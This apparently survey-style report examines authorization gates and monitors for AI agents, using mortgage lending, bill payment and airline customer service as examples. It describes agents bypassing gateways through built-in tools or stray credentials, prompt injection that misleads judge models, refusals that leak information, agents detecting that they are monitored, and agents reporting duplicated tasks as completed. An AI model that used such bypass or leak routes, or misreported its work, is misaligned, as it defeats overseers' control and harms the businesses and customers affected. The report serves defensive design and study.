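*MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the work of a mortgage loan officer. The best model scored 80.8% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed findings and false ones. The models also tended to treat applicants with non-English names as foreign. A method that adjusts for the model's confidence reduced this bias and raised the best score modestly, to 83.6%. An agent that makes this many mistakes should not refuse mortgages on its own.

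Telling the model not to discriminate is the easiest remedy to try. *AgentFairBench* cites a hiring study by Karvonen and Marks in which such instructions worked in bare test prompts but failed once the prompts included realistic detail. In *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025), instructions helped GPT-4o much more than the older GPT-3.5. The same paper found bias when these models made decisions but little when they summarized text, which gives some support for having agents assist with decisions before letting them make decisions themselves.

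### Whether reviewers correct the system

The evidence that a loan officer can catch errors and bias by reviewing each of an agent's recommendations is weak. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked people online to predict loan defaults using a risk score. Participants could not judge how accurate the score was and did not rely on it less when it performed badly. The loan data did not record race, but in a parallel task about defendants awaiting trial, participants showed racial bias in how they used the score. The participants were not professional lenders, and the score came from a conventional model, so trained officers might do better with an agent's written reasoning. They might also do worse, because a fluent explanation can persuade them even if it isn't the real reason for the recommendation.

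It remains unclear whether the newer systems help reviewers make better decisions. CredWise reserves the decision for a person, but Tiwari evaluated only its components and one sample case, not its effect on reviewers' decisions. Han hypothesizes that lenders that distrust an agent's explanations will limit its actions instead of relying on review, but this still needs to be tested in field studies.

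Routine approval, described earlier, is likely to be a problem here too. The lender can measure how often officers overrule wrong recommendations by mixing in files with known errors. Under the SCHUFA ruling, the result could also determine whether the officer or the agent legally made the decision.

### Unequal treatment across many applicants

Even an attentive officer reviews one file at a time, and so does a gate that screens each call. Suppose a lender approves nearly everyone with a high credit score, refuses nearly everyone with a low one and lets its agent decide the middle band. The results for 2,000 applicants from two groups might be:

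| Credit score | Group A: approved | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|
| High | 475 of 500 (95%) | 285 of 300 (95%) |
| Middle | 180 of 300 (60%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| Low | 10 of 200 (5%) | 15 of 300 (5%) |
| All | 665 of 1,000 (66.5%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) |

The policy lets the agent refuse any applicant in the middle band, so every refusal there complies with it. The call that refuses application 30417 is the same whether the agent approves 60% or 40% of similar people in that applicant's group. Unequal treatment can be found only by comparing many runs, so a rule that applies to a single run cannot capture it.

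Outcome monitoring compares the runs afterwards. The overall gap in approval rates between the two groups is 20.5 percentage points. If the agent had approved 60% of group B's middle band, as it did for group A, it would have approved 240 people there instead of 160, and group B's overall rate would have been 54%. So 8 points of the gap come from the agent treating people with similar scores differently, and the other 12.5 come from group B having fewer high scores.

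The two parts now have different legal standing in the United States. The 8 points could be evidence of intentional discrimination, which is still illegal, if for example the agent responds to names. The 12.5 points come from a neutral rule with unequal effects, a kind of practice the effects test covered until July 2026. For a mortgage, the Fair Housing Act may still apply.

With 2,000 applicants, a gap as large as the one in the middle band would arise by chance less than once in a million times. With 200, the agent would have approved 18 of 30 people in group A and 16 of 40 in group B, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. A small lender may therefore need many months of decisions to tell whether a gap like this is due to chance, or may never be able to.

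A gate could keep running totals for each group, as it does for a daily spending cap, but it should not act on them by itself. If it blocked the next refusal because group B's approval rate was too low, it would be deciding one person's loan by their group. The lender should instead stop the agent from deciding the middle band and find the cause. It can rerun the 700 middle-band files with the names exchanged. If the decisions change, the model is reacting to names. If they don't, the cause may be something else that differs between the groups, such as address, type of job or the documents the agent asked for.

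If group B's middle-band borrowers later default less often than group A's, the agent probably held group B to a stricter standard in that band. But the lender can't learn from its own loans whether the applicants the agent refused would have repaid.

Comparing credit decisions across groups requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. *De-Biasing Models of Biased Decisions* (2024) explains that the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act requires US lenders to ask mortgage applicants about race and ethnicity, although the answer must not affect the decision. For most other consumer loans, Regulation B generally prohibits lenders from asking. Lenders can instead estimate race from surnames and addresses, but errors in those estimates make the comparison less accurate.

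A lender can also do some of this monitoring before the harm occurs. Within the 30-day limit, it can hold a week's refusals, compare approval rates within each score band and send the letters only if nothing looks wrong. Every refused applicant then waits up to a week longer before trying another lender.

Outsiders have fewer options. Lenders guard their algorithms as trade secrets, so statistics on outcomes may be the only way to detect bias in them, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Risks Defanging Fair Lending Enforcement as AI Use Grows* (2025). Comparisons across lenders matter because many use the same software. In mortgage filings from six large states between 2019 and 2023, Han found that two systems evaluated between 77.7% and 90.0% of automated credit decisions each year. A flaw in either would affect thousands of lenders, each of which might have too few cases to notice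 it. Outside comparison of small-business loans has become harder because a CFPB rule of 1 May 2026 removed prices and denial reasons from the data lenders must report.

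## Security weaknesses of checking every call

Every control described so far works only on the calls that reach it. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made this a design principle, called complete mediation, which requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. The check must cover start-up, recovery and maintenance as well as normal work, and the system needs a foolproof way to identify who is making each request. They were also wary of designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since.

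For the bill-paying agent, every way of moving the company's money has to go through the gate, including any script the agent writes for itself. The gate also needs reliable evidence of whose request each payment carries out, which a bank key shared by everyone cannot provide. It has to check the exact payment that goes out, at the moment it is sent. Meeting these requirements creates a new problem, because one component then holds the credentials for every tool.

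### Routes around the gate

Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, connected agents to an external gateway but left their runtimes' built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model used the built-in tools to carry out the sensitive action and bypassed the gateway, so the gateway's rules never applied. A stray credential gives an agent a similar way around checks, as the token that the PocketOS agent found did.

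*CONTINUITY* (2026) reproduces the problem in one of its tests. Its software issues signed permits for protected actions, and the test adds a direct path that needs no permit. The protected effect then happens even though every permit check on the normal path still works.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists the routes that a gate has to cover and treats them as part of its security claim. If a company leaves one open, the claim no longer holds for that route. In simplified form, the list is:

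| Kind of effect | What the gate has to control | A way around it to test for |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Writing, deleting, moving and generating files | A helper program that changes files directly |
| Shell commands | The command, its settings and its working folder | Command text copied from an untrusted source |
| Network requests | The address, recipient and method | A second program that sends the same request |
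| Code repositories | Patches, branches and automatic build steps | An approved patch applied to a different version |
| Agent memory | Saving, retrieving and summarizing notes | A note whose source label is missing or out of date |
| Other agents | The task and the permissions passed on | Data that comes back without a label |

Developers can easily miscount these paths. An early version of *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts tool checks inside the operating system, reported 123 paths from agent to system, all of them checked. A later count found 59 paths, 43 of them checked, and the author withdrew the claim. The checks covered every MCP tool call, but six known paths through lower-level system requests were still unchecked.

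*Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. For an action *a*, it claims that nothing can bypass the gate only if

¬∃*p* [Reachable(*p*) ∧ EffectEq(*p*, *a*) ∧ BypassesAuth(*p*, *a*)].

The agent must have no available path that produces the same effect as the action without authorization. Only 110 of 250 cases (44%) met this condition. In the other 140, the system ran the action in isolation and checked the result before committing it. The audit covers only the paths that somebody thought to include and misses effects that the test environment cannot observe.

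Kodathala offers three ways to stop an agent from bypassing the gateway through its built-in tools. The weakest is a program that scans the runtime's configuration and raises an error if it finds tools that overlap with the gateway's. A stronger one puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest keeps all credentials on the gateway. The agent refers to them by name, so a tool that bypasses the gateway has no key to use. This protects a bank account, but not a local file that the agent can delete without a key.

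*Kairos* (2026) instead places its monitor at the edge of an isolated machine, where all the agent's traffic has to pass, whichever tool produced it. A check at dispatch receives only the actions the agent declares. However, a monitor at the edge has to approximate where data came from, and the user's intent cannot be specified in advance, so the monitor will sometimes block legitimate work or let an attack through.

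### Changes between approval and execution

If a bookkeeper approves a $480 payment to a paper supplier at 10:00 and the runtime sends it at 10:20, the model may have revised the call in between, or someone may have replaced the tool behind the name `transfer`. An approval recorded only as "yes" would apply to whatever call the runtime sends next.

The remedy is to bind the approval to the exact call, for one use and a short time. Das (2026), in *tool_use Is Not invoke()*, sets out a way to do this for the tool-call formats of Anthropic, OpenAI and MCP. It is an individual proposal with no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes internet standards. The runtime first puts the arguments into a fixed layout, so that the same values always produce the same text, and then computes a hash of that text. Simplified, the record of the bookkeeper's approval could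 be:

```json
{
  "tool": "transfer",
  "server": "payments.example",
  "arguments_digest": "hash of {\"amount\":48000,\"to\":\"20417733\"}",
  "expires_at": "10:30",
  "used": false
}
```

Just before the payment goes out, the gate computes the hash again and lets the call run only if

hash(arguments now) = hash(arguments approved), the time is before 10:30, and `used` is false.

If the amount has changed to 480,000 cents, the hashes differ and the gate blocks the call. The `server` field stops another server from offering a tool with the same name. Das also requires a separate authorization for each call when a model emits several at once, so approval of a search cannot cover a payment requested at the same time.

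The gate has to check `used` and change it in a single step, or two copies of the call could both pass. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a sample payment program. In each of 100 trials, 32 simultaneous attempts were made to use the same permission, and exactly one succeeded. The program kept its records in one computer's memory, so a company that runs several copies of its gate would still have to make them share a single record. The proposal also ties each permission to the policy version and the evidence behind the decision, so the gate has to decide again if the supplier's record changes after the approval.

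A hash of the arguments does not cover what the arguments refer to. The command `make clean && make` has the same hash before and after someone edits the project file that determines what it deletes. Clicks in a browser have a similar problem, so Das would compute the hash from the values in the form rather than from the model's description of them. If the software cannot read those values, it should refuse the click or ask a person.

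An agent can also keep acting while it waits for approval. Khan (2026) tested six open-source agent frameworks in *Stop Means Stop*. Five of them offer an approval step before an action: LangGraph in its Python and JavaScript versions, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI's Agents SDK. In all five, a request for approval paused only its own branch. If the agent had started a payment on a parallel branch, the payment went out while the approver was still deciding, and a refusal came too late to stop it.

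Language models running on unmodified frameworks caused this in 215 of 1,200 runs, and it happened every time a model planned its work that way. On more realistic customer-service tasks, models made their changes one at a time and the problem did not appear, though prompt injection could cause it. Khan's remedy, SoundGate, is a separate program that holds every effect until the person decides. As long as every effect passed through it, SoundGate blocked all the failures in the tests, and it added about a millisecond to each write.

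### What a refusal reveals

*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, April 2026) describes how refusing a call can leak information, though designers often treat a blocked call as the end of an attack. Suppose planted instructions lead an agent to request a protected file, and the gate answers "permission denied" instead of "file not found". The agent hasn't read the file, but it can now email an outsider that the file exists. Labels that follow data cannot catch this, because the file's contents never entered the conversation.

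One refusal reveals little, but an agent can make many requests. If each answer is only yes or no, *n* answers can distinguish up to 2ⁿ possibilities, so 20 well-chosen requests could in principle identify one item among a million. Chinaei also cites an experiment in which advanced agents worked out from blocked actions alone that something was monitoring them.

Some gates reveal more than they need to. Kodathala's gateway returns a reason with each refusal, such as the forbidden path or the role that lacks permission. It also does not count refused calls toward its rate limits, so that an attacker cannot use up a user's allowance with failed requests. As a result, those limits do not slow an agent that is testing what the gate refuses.

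Chinaei's defence, called ARM, adds each refusal to a graph of the run and links it to the next tool call. If a call depends on an earlier refusal in this way, ARM blocks it. Chinaei compared ARM with a simple check that asked only whether a value had appeared earlier in the run:

| Scenario | Simple check | ARM |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reports what it inferred from a refusal | Missed | Blocked |
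| Untrusted text passes through a formatting tool and then into an email | Missed | Blocked |
| A contact record combines a trusted name with an attacker's email address | Missed | Blocked |

ARM took less than a millisecond per decision. Chinaei wrote each scenario so that the result would depend on one of ARM's features. The perfect score therefore shows that the method can work, but not how many leaks it would stop in practice.

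Chinaei did not measure false blocks, and they could be frequent. In the supplier-list example, the gate refused a transfer, and the agent then looked up the supplier and tried again. If ARM's rule applied to every kind of call, it would block that lookup because the lookup comes straight after a refusal. Restricting the rule to calls that send something outside the company would avoid this. ARM can also miss a leak that happens several steps after the refusal.

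A simpler precaution is for the gate to return the same response whether a file is missing or forbidden, and to record the detailed reason in a log that the agent cannot read. This makes it harder for an honest agent to correct a mistyped file name. The gate must still report to the agent that the action did not happen. *Kairos* requires this because an agent might otherwise continue as if a refused email had been sent.

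### One gateway, many keys

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended sharing as little machinery as possible between users, since a fault in a shared part affects everyone who depends on it. A gateway that holds every credential goes against this advice. Kodathala acknowledges that an intruder who fully controls the gateway's computer defeats the design.

Something similar happened in May 2026 to Composio, whose platform connects agents to other services and stores the credentials for those connections. Kapoor (2026), in *The Composio Breach*, an account published by a security vendor, reports that attackers took about 5,241 API keys and 5,001 tokens for the code-hosting site GitHub. They started with a token for one employee's Gmail account, which let them intercept sign-in links.

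Composio (2026) gave its customers about two days to replace all their keys before the old ones stopped working, and recommended that they ask their own users to revoke the tokens for connected accounts. According to Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026), the breach affected the GitHub tokens of a small number of Hyperagent's customers, although nobody had broken into Hyperagent's own systems. Those customers were exposed through Composio, a supplier to Hyperagent that they may never have heard of.

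Attackers can exploit flaws in the code that checks calls. LiteLLM, a gateway that companies put in front of language models, holds the credentials for those models. When checking a caller's key, the gateway inserted it directly into a database query, according to OSV's *LiteLLM*, an entry in a public database of software flaws. Someone without a valid key could therefore alter the query to read the gateway's database and perhaps change it. LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer, advised customers in *Security Update* to install a corrected version. Attackers were exploiting the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure* (2026).

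The best protection is to limit what a stolen gateway credential can do. If the key that the bank issues to the gateway can pay only listed suppliers up to a daily limit, an intruder who uses it faces the same limits. Short-lived capability tokens also limit an intruder, unless the intruder controls the system that issues them. Keys that give access to the gateway need limits as well. *AI Agent Gateway* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an open-source gateway from the security company Tuskira that checks each MCP call against a profile of permitted tools. If a key is not tied to one profile, anyone who steals it can request any profile.

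Logs are another target for attackers because they can contain prompts, code and customers' data. Tuskira's demonstration setup stores prompts and code. Kodathala encrypts such records, but the gateway holds the decryption key, so the encryption protects them better against theft of the database than against a compromised gateway.

Each entry in Kodathala's log includes a hash of the previous one, so changing an entry breaks the chain and reveals the tampering. But an intruder with full access could rewrite the entire log and recompute every hash. The company can detect this only if it regularly copies the latest hash to storage that the intruder cannot alter.

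### A judge that reads the attacker's text

Ray's experiments showed that a short false note can make a model acting as judge miss violations. Anthropic's auto mode reduces this risk by withholding tool results from its classifier. But the classifier still receives each call's arguments, and when an agent forwards an email, those arguments contain whatever the sender wrote. A judge that relies on a tool's description can be misled in a similar way, because an untrusted server may have written the description.

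Reusing a language model's approvals can extend one mistake to many actions. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks the requests that an agent's programs make to the operating system, such as opening a file. It uses a prepared list for expected requests and asks a language model whether each of the others is necessary and safe. Because one command can make thousands of requests, the system reuses each answer for the rest of the run. The model can also extend an approval from one file to everything in its folder. If an attacker deceives the model once, the agent could open every file there without another review. A more cautious design would limit each saved approval to the exact request and discard it once the agent reads untrusted material.

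Chinaei avoids the problem by keeping models out of the decision, arguing that a defence that relies on the model under attack inherits its weaknesses. A company that needs a model to judge some rules can let it block calls but not approve them, the same compromise suggested earlier for fraud scores.

A model that looks for harmful content may miss unauthorized actions even when nobody has deceived it. Kodathala gave eight attack prompts to a content-safety classifier, which flagged four. The prompts asked in ordinary language for actions that the person had no right to request. Whether someone may issue a refund depends on who they are, which a company can look up.

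### Errors in the policy and the limits of proof

An overly strict rule is noticeable because it blocks legitimate work. In Kodathala's small test, a list of approved payees blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. A rule that is too loose is harder to notice because nothing stops working.

Verified policy engines address part of this problem with computer-checked proofs. In Tether, Sistla and colleagues proved, for instance, that adding a permissive rule in their policy language can never cancel a rule that forbids something, and that changing the order of the rules never changes a decision. They also proved properties of their particular policy, including that an agent that has read sensitive or untrusted data cannot then gain administrator powers.

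These proofs concern a simplified description of what the agent does. Tether watches a command's requests to the operating system and translates them into eleven kinds of action, such as "copy" or "upload". If the translation misses a way of copying a file, the "secret" label does not follow the data, and the secret can leave even though the proof is still valid. To look for such gaps, Sistla and colleagues generated chains of file operations, ran each through randomly chosen mechanisms and compared Tether's decisions with the correct ones. Such testing can find errors but cannot show that none remain.

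The proofs also assume that the operating system, the tracing tool and the network proxy work correctly, and that someone has labelled the sensitive files. In Tether's introductory example, every file without a label counts as public, so an agent could send out an unlabelled customer list without breaking any rule. Tether currently decrypts secure web traffic only for the simulated sites in its tests, so it would need further work to inspect uploads to real sites.

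Tether does not yet track what happens inside databases or in programs that keep running after a command ends, but it can block such actions or refer them to a person. Sistla and colleagues calculate that a policy of doing so would intercept a further 36.3% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena. This would close the gap but also interrupt much ordinary server work.

Khan's SoundGate has a similar limit. Khan proved properties of a model of its decision logic, then compared the model with the working program over 12 million operations and found no differences. Khan describes this comparison as evidence, not proof, that the program matches the model. The guarantee also assumes that every effect passes through SoundGate. A bank key forgotten on the agent's computer would make that assumption false, even though the proof would still be correct.

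## Reliability costs of checking every call

A gate that checks every tool call delays each one and sometimes blocks a harmless one, even if no attacker can get around it. In *AEGIS*, Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) measured both effects for a gate that runs no language model. Aegis pauses the agent when the model emits a tool call, collects all the text in the arguments, compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks, and then applies the company's rules. Over 1,000 calls on a local setup, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99% of calls took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. It wrongly blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%.

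### Fifty calls in a row

The delay hardly matters. A task with 50 calls takes about 0.4 seconds longer, while the model needs somewhere between one and 30 seconds for each reply. The false blocks matter more. If each good call has the same independent chance *f* of a false block, the chance of at least one in *n* calls is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For Aegis and 50 calls, that is 1 − 0.988⁵⁰, or about 45%. The other two rates in this table are those of Claude Code's auto mode:

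| Good calls blocked | 10 calls | 50 calls | 200 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4% (auto mode, both stages) | 4% | 18% | 55% |
| 1.2% (Aegis) | 11% | 45% | 91% |
| 8.5% (auto mode, quick stage only) | 59% | 99% | Over 99.9% |

The 45% is a rough estimate because it rests on only six errors in 500 calls. Sampling error alone would allow anything from about 24% to 73%. The errors were also not independent. In all six, the gate blocked a legitimate database query with OR in its conditions, such as a search for customers in Leeds or York, because such queries resemble a common attack on databases. An agent that writes sales reports would therefore be blocked repeatedly, while one that only reads files might never be. The average is still 0.6 false blocks per 50 calls, but the blocks are concentrated in fewer tasks. Retrying a blocked query doesn't help, because a fixed pattern gives the same result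 every time. But an operator who spots the cause can remove all six errors with one exception for that tool.

A single refusal can also cause the calls that follow it to fail. In tests of *LEANGUARD* (2026), a gate with Lean-verified rules, the policy blocked agents from registering patients in a set of medical tasks. Most of the later calls then failed because the patient did not exist.

Gates that call a model are slower. In *Governed MCP*, a 7-billion-parameter model scores calls one at a time, which limits the whole system to about 2.8 calls per second. If 20 agents each make a call at once, the last one waits about 7 seconds. Claude Code limits this delay because many calls skip its classifier, and the classifier's second stage can reuse nearly all of the text that the first has already processed.

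A false block need not end the task. When auto mode refuses a call, it returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to look for a safer way and not to work around the block. According to Anthropic, the agent then typically has to retry only once after a false block. At Gusto, one of Anthropic's customers, about 10% of sessions include a refusal, some of them presumably correct. False blocks that cluster, as with those OR queries, could still end a run with no user present, because such a run stops after three refusals in a row.

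Calls that wait for a person take far longer than automatic checks. Aegis checks for a reviewer's answer every two seconds and times out after five minutes, so one unanswered request can cause about 700 times as much delay as all 50 automatic checks combined.

### When the gate itself fails

A gate can crash, lose its connection to the rules or get no reply from its model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) calls a gate fail-closed if it refuses calls when this happens and fail-open if it lets them through.

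Governed MCP fails closed, so an outage of its model stops every tool call on the system, including harmless ones. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* fail open. If one crashes, the software logs the error and runs the call, so that a bug in a gate cannot stop legitimate work. But an attacker who can overload a gate, or crash it with unusual input, could disable it.

Developers can also build a fail-open gate by accident. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (2026) describes an optional policy checker in a released coding agent. The checker asks a model whether a proposed call complies with the rules, and it treats an empty reply, an unreadable reply or a failed request as permission. It allows the call in five of its six possible outcomes. Two later safeguards would refuse the call if they received an error, but the checker has already turned the error into an approval.

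According to Anthropic's *Error reference*, Claude Code's auto mode refuses an action when its classifier is overloaded or returns an unreadable answer, while reads, searches and edits in the working folder continue. If the conversation has grown too long for the classifier, the user gets an ordinary approval prompt. An unattended run stops instead, since the conversation will only get longer.

The bill-paying company could make the same kind of distinction:

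| Call | While the gate is down | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading ordinary company records | Let it through and log it as unchecked | It changes nothing, and the agent can go on working |
| Reading secrets, or fetching an outside web address | Refuse | The agent could later send out the secret, and a web request can itself carry data |
| Paying a supplier | Hold it until the gate is back | A payment an hour late rarely costs much, and a wrong wire may be lost for good |
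| Deleting data | Refuse | The data can wait |
| Stopping a payment or blocking a card | Allow it under a rule written beforehand | Waiting could increase the loss |

The last row comes from robotics. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a gate for robots controlled by a language model, fails closed for ordinary actions but approves a short list of emergency actions in advance, such as stopping all motion or calling for human help. It also requires that the robot never carry out the model's raw command when the gate has crashed.

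Calls that no gate evaluated need their own category in the log. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* labels them "unevaluated". Counting them as compliant would overstate the agent's reliability, and counting them as violations would understate it.

### Payments with an unknown outcome

A network fault can make an approved payment go out twice:

1. The runtime sends the $480 transfer to the paper supplier.
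2. The bank pays.
3. The bank's reply gets lost, and the runtime reports a timeout to the model.
4. The model has no confirmation, so it calls `transfer` again.
5. The bank pays another $480.

Each call is valid on its own, and a $1,000 daily cap would allow both. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to the first attempt and repeats on every retry:

```http
POST /transfers
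Idempotency-Key: call_7

{"to": "20417733", "amount": 48000}
```

The bank stores the key together with the result. If a second request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the first receipt and moves no money. This works when the runtime repeats its own request. It fails when the model composes a new one, if the runtime takes its key from the identifier of the tool call:

| Request | Key | What the bank does |
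|---|---|---|
| First attempt | `call_7` | Pays $480 |
| Runtime repeats the request | `call_7` | Returns the first receipt |
| Model writes a new call for the same invoice | `call_9` | Pays another $480 |

Computing the key from the content of the call helps only partly. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) uses

*k* = hash(agent, action, payload, time bucket).

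If the model writes "Invoice 118" in the payment note on the first attempt and "Inv. 118, paper" on the retry, the payload changes and so does the key. The key also changes if the retry falls into the next time bucket. Conversely, two separate orders for $480 on the same afternoon could produce the same key, and the bank would then ignore the second payment. A better key for invoices identifies the debt itself, for example by the supplier and invoice number in the company's own records. Ordinary code should create and save this key before the first attempt.

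*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested how agents handle faults such as lost replies and delayed requests in 25,930 simulated runs with billing, email, ticketing and other services. When the service had acted but its reply was lost, the six strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5% of runs, because they looked up the result before trying again. When the request was still on its way and took effect 90 seconds later, the same models duplicated the action in 56% of runs.

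No amount of checking can fully solve the second case, as Li proves. Suppose a payment times out and the account shows no trace of it. Either the bank never received the request, or the bank is still processing it. An agent that always gets the payment made in the first case must send it again within some time *T*. Let δ be the time the bank takes in the second case and λ the lag before a payment becomes visible in the account. If

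δ > *T* + λ,

the agent has the same information in both cases when it retries, so it retries in both, and in the second the bank pays twice. Waiting works if the bank guarantees a short maximum processing time. In Li's simulation with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before retrying still left duplicates in 16% of runs.

Keys did much better. When every service accepted them, four models attached one in 98% of runs without being told to, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 retries of delayed requests that reused the original key caused a duplicate, compared with 68% of the 56 retries whose first attempt had carried no key. The agent made up a new key for two retries, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both caused duplicates. Li recommends that the runtime fix one key for each intended action and overwrite any key the model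 supplies.

A model can also pick the wrong key when its prompt contains several. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a valid key and, in some prompts, an extra invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna used the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called the invalid key an "alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "candidate recovery key". Two stronger models chose correctly every time. The models ran with no reasoning effort, which made the test harder. The runtime can avoid the problem by keeping keys out of the conversation.

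Keys also expire. The service in RetryBench keeps them for 24 hours. After that, reusing a key no longer justifies retrying a payment, and the company needs the bank's record that the first payment failed permanently before sending another.

Many programming libraries automatically resend a request that has timed out, which can duplicate an action before the model knows of any problem. In Li's tests, this lowered the share of runs in which every action happened exactly once from 72% to 50%. Agents seldom noticed the duplicates, and reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that had one.

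Preventing a second payment doesn't establish whether the first one happened. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) crashed an agent's runtime at known points and restarted it. The complete system repeated none of 200 actions, compared with 117 for each simpler design. When Xu switched off reconciliation, the step that compares the runtime's records with those of the receiving service, the system still repeated nothing, but all 100 actions that had taken effect just before a crash remained marked as unclear, so the bookkeeper would not know whether the supplier had been paid. Cordon's rule of not resending a message that may already have gone out is sensible for an email service that accepts no keys, but a person then has to find out whether the message was sent.

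If the gate marks the bookkeeper's one-use approval as used when the first attempt goes out, it will refuse a legitimate retry. Asking the bookkeeper for a new approval risks a duplicate payment. The gate should instead let the same approval cover repeated requests with the same key.

### Two payments under one cap

A daily cap can fail when calls run in parallel. Suppose the company allows $1,000 a day to one supplier, has sent nothing yet, and two agents each propose a $600 transfer at the same moment:

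| Moment | First transfer | Second transfer | Recorded total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The gate reads $0 | The gate reads $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $600 is under $1,000, so it allows the call | $600 is under $1,000, so it allows the call | $0 |
| 3 | The bank pays | The bank pays | $1,200 |

The gate has to check the total and add the new amount in one step that nothing can interrupt. A database can do both in a single command:

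```sql
UPDATE daily_totals SET total = total + 600
WHERE recipient = '20417733' AND day = '2026-12-04'
  AND total + 600 <= 1000;
```

The first transfer changes the row to $600. The database makes the second transfer wait for that change, then tests the condition again and changes nothing, because $1,200 is too much. The gate allows a payment only if the command changed a row, so the money is reserved before it leaves.

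In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reproduced the fault with agents that spend money on calls to a language model. Three agents shared a budget of 60 units, and each call cost 23. With no reservation, all three passed the check before any had recorded its spending, and together they spent 69. This happened in all 30 trials, but the trials were nearly identical, so they show how the fault works and not how often it occurs. With a lock and a reservation, the agents never went over the budget. Khan's catalogue of 63 confirmed budget overruns in agent software, drawn from public bug reports, includes 11 of this type.

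Reserving budget before a call can block other calls that would have fit under the cap. In Khan's locked version, only one of the three agents got to run. The price of a model call isn't known beforehand, so each agent reserved 31 units. Two reservations came to 62, though two calls would have cost only 46. Payments avoid this problem because their amounts are fixed, unless the outcome of a payment is unknown. *Agent libOS* (2026), a system that manages agents' resources, releases a reservation if it can certify that the call never started. Otherwise, it charges the maximum unless it has a better measurement. In the supplier example, a $600 transfer that timed out would stay in the total until the bank's records showed whether it went through, and the gate would refuse another $600 that day even if the first had failed. This error is safer than releasing the reservation too early, which would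 let the company exceed the cap.

### What an agent does after a refusal

Developers often test a gate on recorded runs by checking which calls it would have blocked. This can give a good estimate of the first refusal in a run, but it gives no evidence of what the agent would have done next, because in the recording the call went through.

Ray proves that this information cannot be recovered from the recordings. Two agents can have identical recorded runs and identical scores from a judge, but after a refusal, one stops and the other proposes a new violation. A gate that must prevent every violation then has to block more calls from the second agent, and the recordings cannot show this difference. AWS's log-only mode for new rules has the same limit, because a rule in that mode never refuses a call.

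In live tests, Ray ran the same 389 attacked tasks with and without a gate based on a judge with 7 billion parameters. The attack succeeded only without the gate in 29 tasks and only with it in 22, a net gain of seven that was too small to distinguish from chance. A replay of recorded runs would have missed all 22, because it can reveal attacks that a gate would have stopped but not attacks that follow from its refusals. Some of the 22 probably reflect chance differences between runs. The stricter judge did better, with 34 attacks succeeding only without the gate and five only with it, but it blocked most calls.

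The wording of a gate's messages can also change an agent's behaviour. One of Li's safeguards sent the model a message saying that the result would be verified before any identical retry. GPT-6 Sol referred 12% of the delayed requests to a human operator without this safeguard and 3% with it, because it relied on the promised check, which could not detect a request still on its way. Duplicates rose from 50% to 71%. Li suggests attaching keys silently, or stating that the outcome is uncertain without promising to resolve it.

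Teams therefore need paired live runs in a test environment, in which the agent receives the actual refusals. These take more time and money than replaying a log, and teams have to repeat them when the model changes.

### When gates help the agent finish

Refusing a call sometimes improves the agent's work. *Reason Less, Verify More* tested four simple gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the policy forbids. If the agent cancels a ticket the customer had no right to cancel, the tool reports success. In 78% of failures with the small model GPT-4o mini, the final records were wrong but no tool had raised an error.

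Each gate reads the records and applies one rule before a write. One refuses a cancellation unless the fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken allow it. The others cover baggage, changes to the number of passengers, and writes to records that the agent has not read. Each refusal comes with a reason, so the agent can try something else.

| Test | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
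| GPT-4o mini, 50 tasks run 5 times each | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| The same, 15 new runs of each task | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, tasks completed in all 5 runs | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.2, 50 tasks run 5 times each | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks in which a gate intervened. On these, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%, while the change on the other 24 tasks was small enough to be due to chance. The GPT-5.2 result is weaker evidence because it has not been repeated and its lower bound is close to zero. Both models are also old. The gates were especially useful when customers lied. In one task, a customer gives false information to get a cancellation, and the gate checks the booking instead of relying on the customer's account. Agents handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts with gates and in at most one of 16 without them.

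Nearly all of the benefit came from the cancellation gate, the only one whose removal lowered the success rate. In an audit, it refused 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate refused 42, only 2 of them correctly, but a team that looked only at the overall gain would have kept it. The researchers wrote the gates from the policy and tested them on the same tasks, so the gates might do less well on new tasks. Part of the gain may also come from the explanation given with each refusal rather than from the block.

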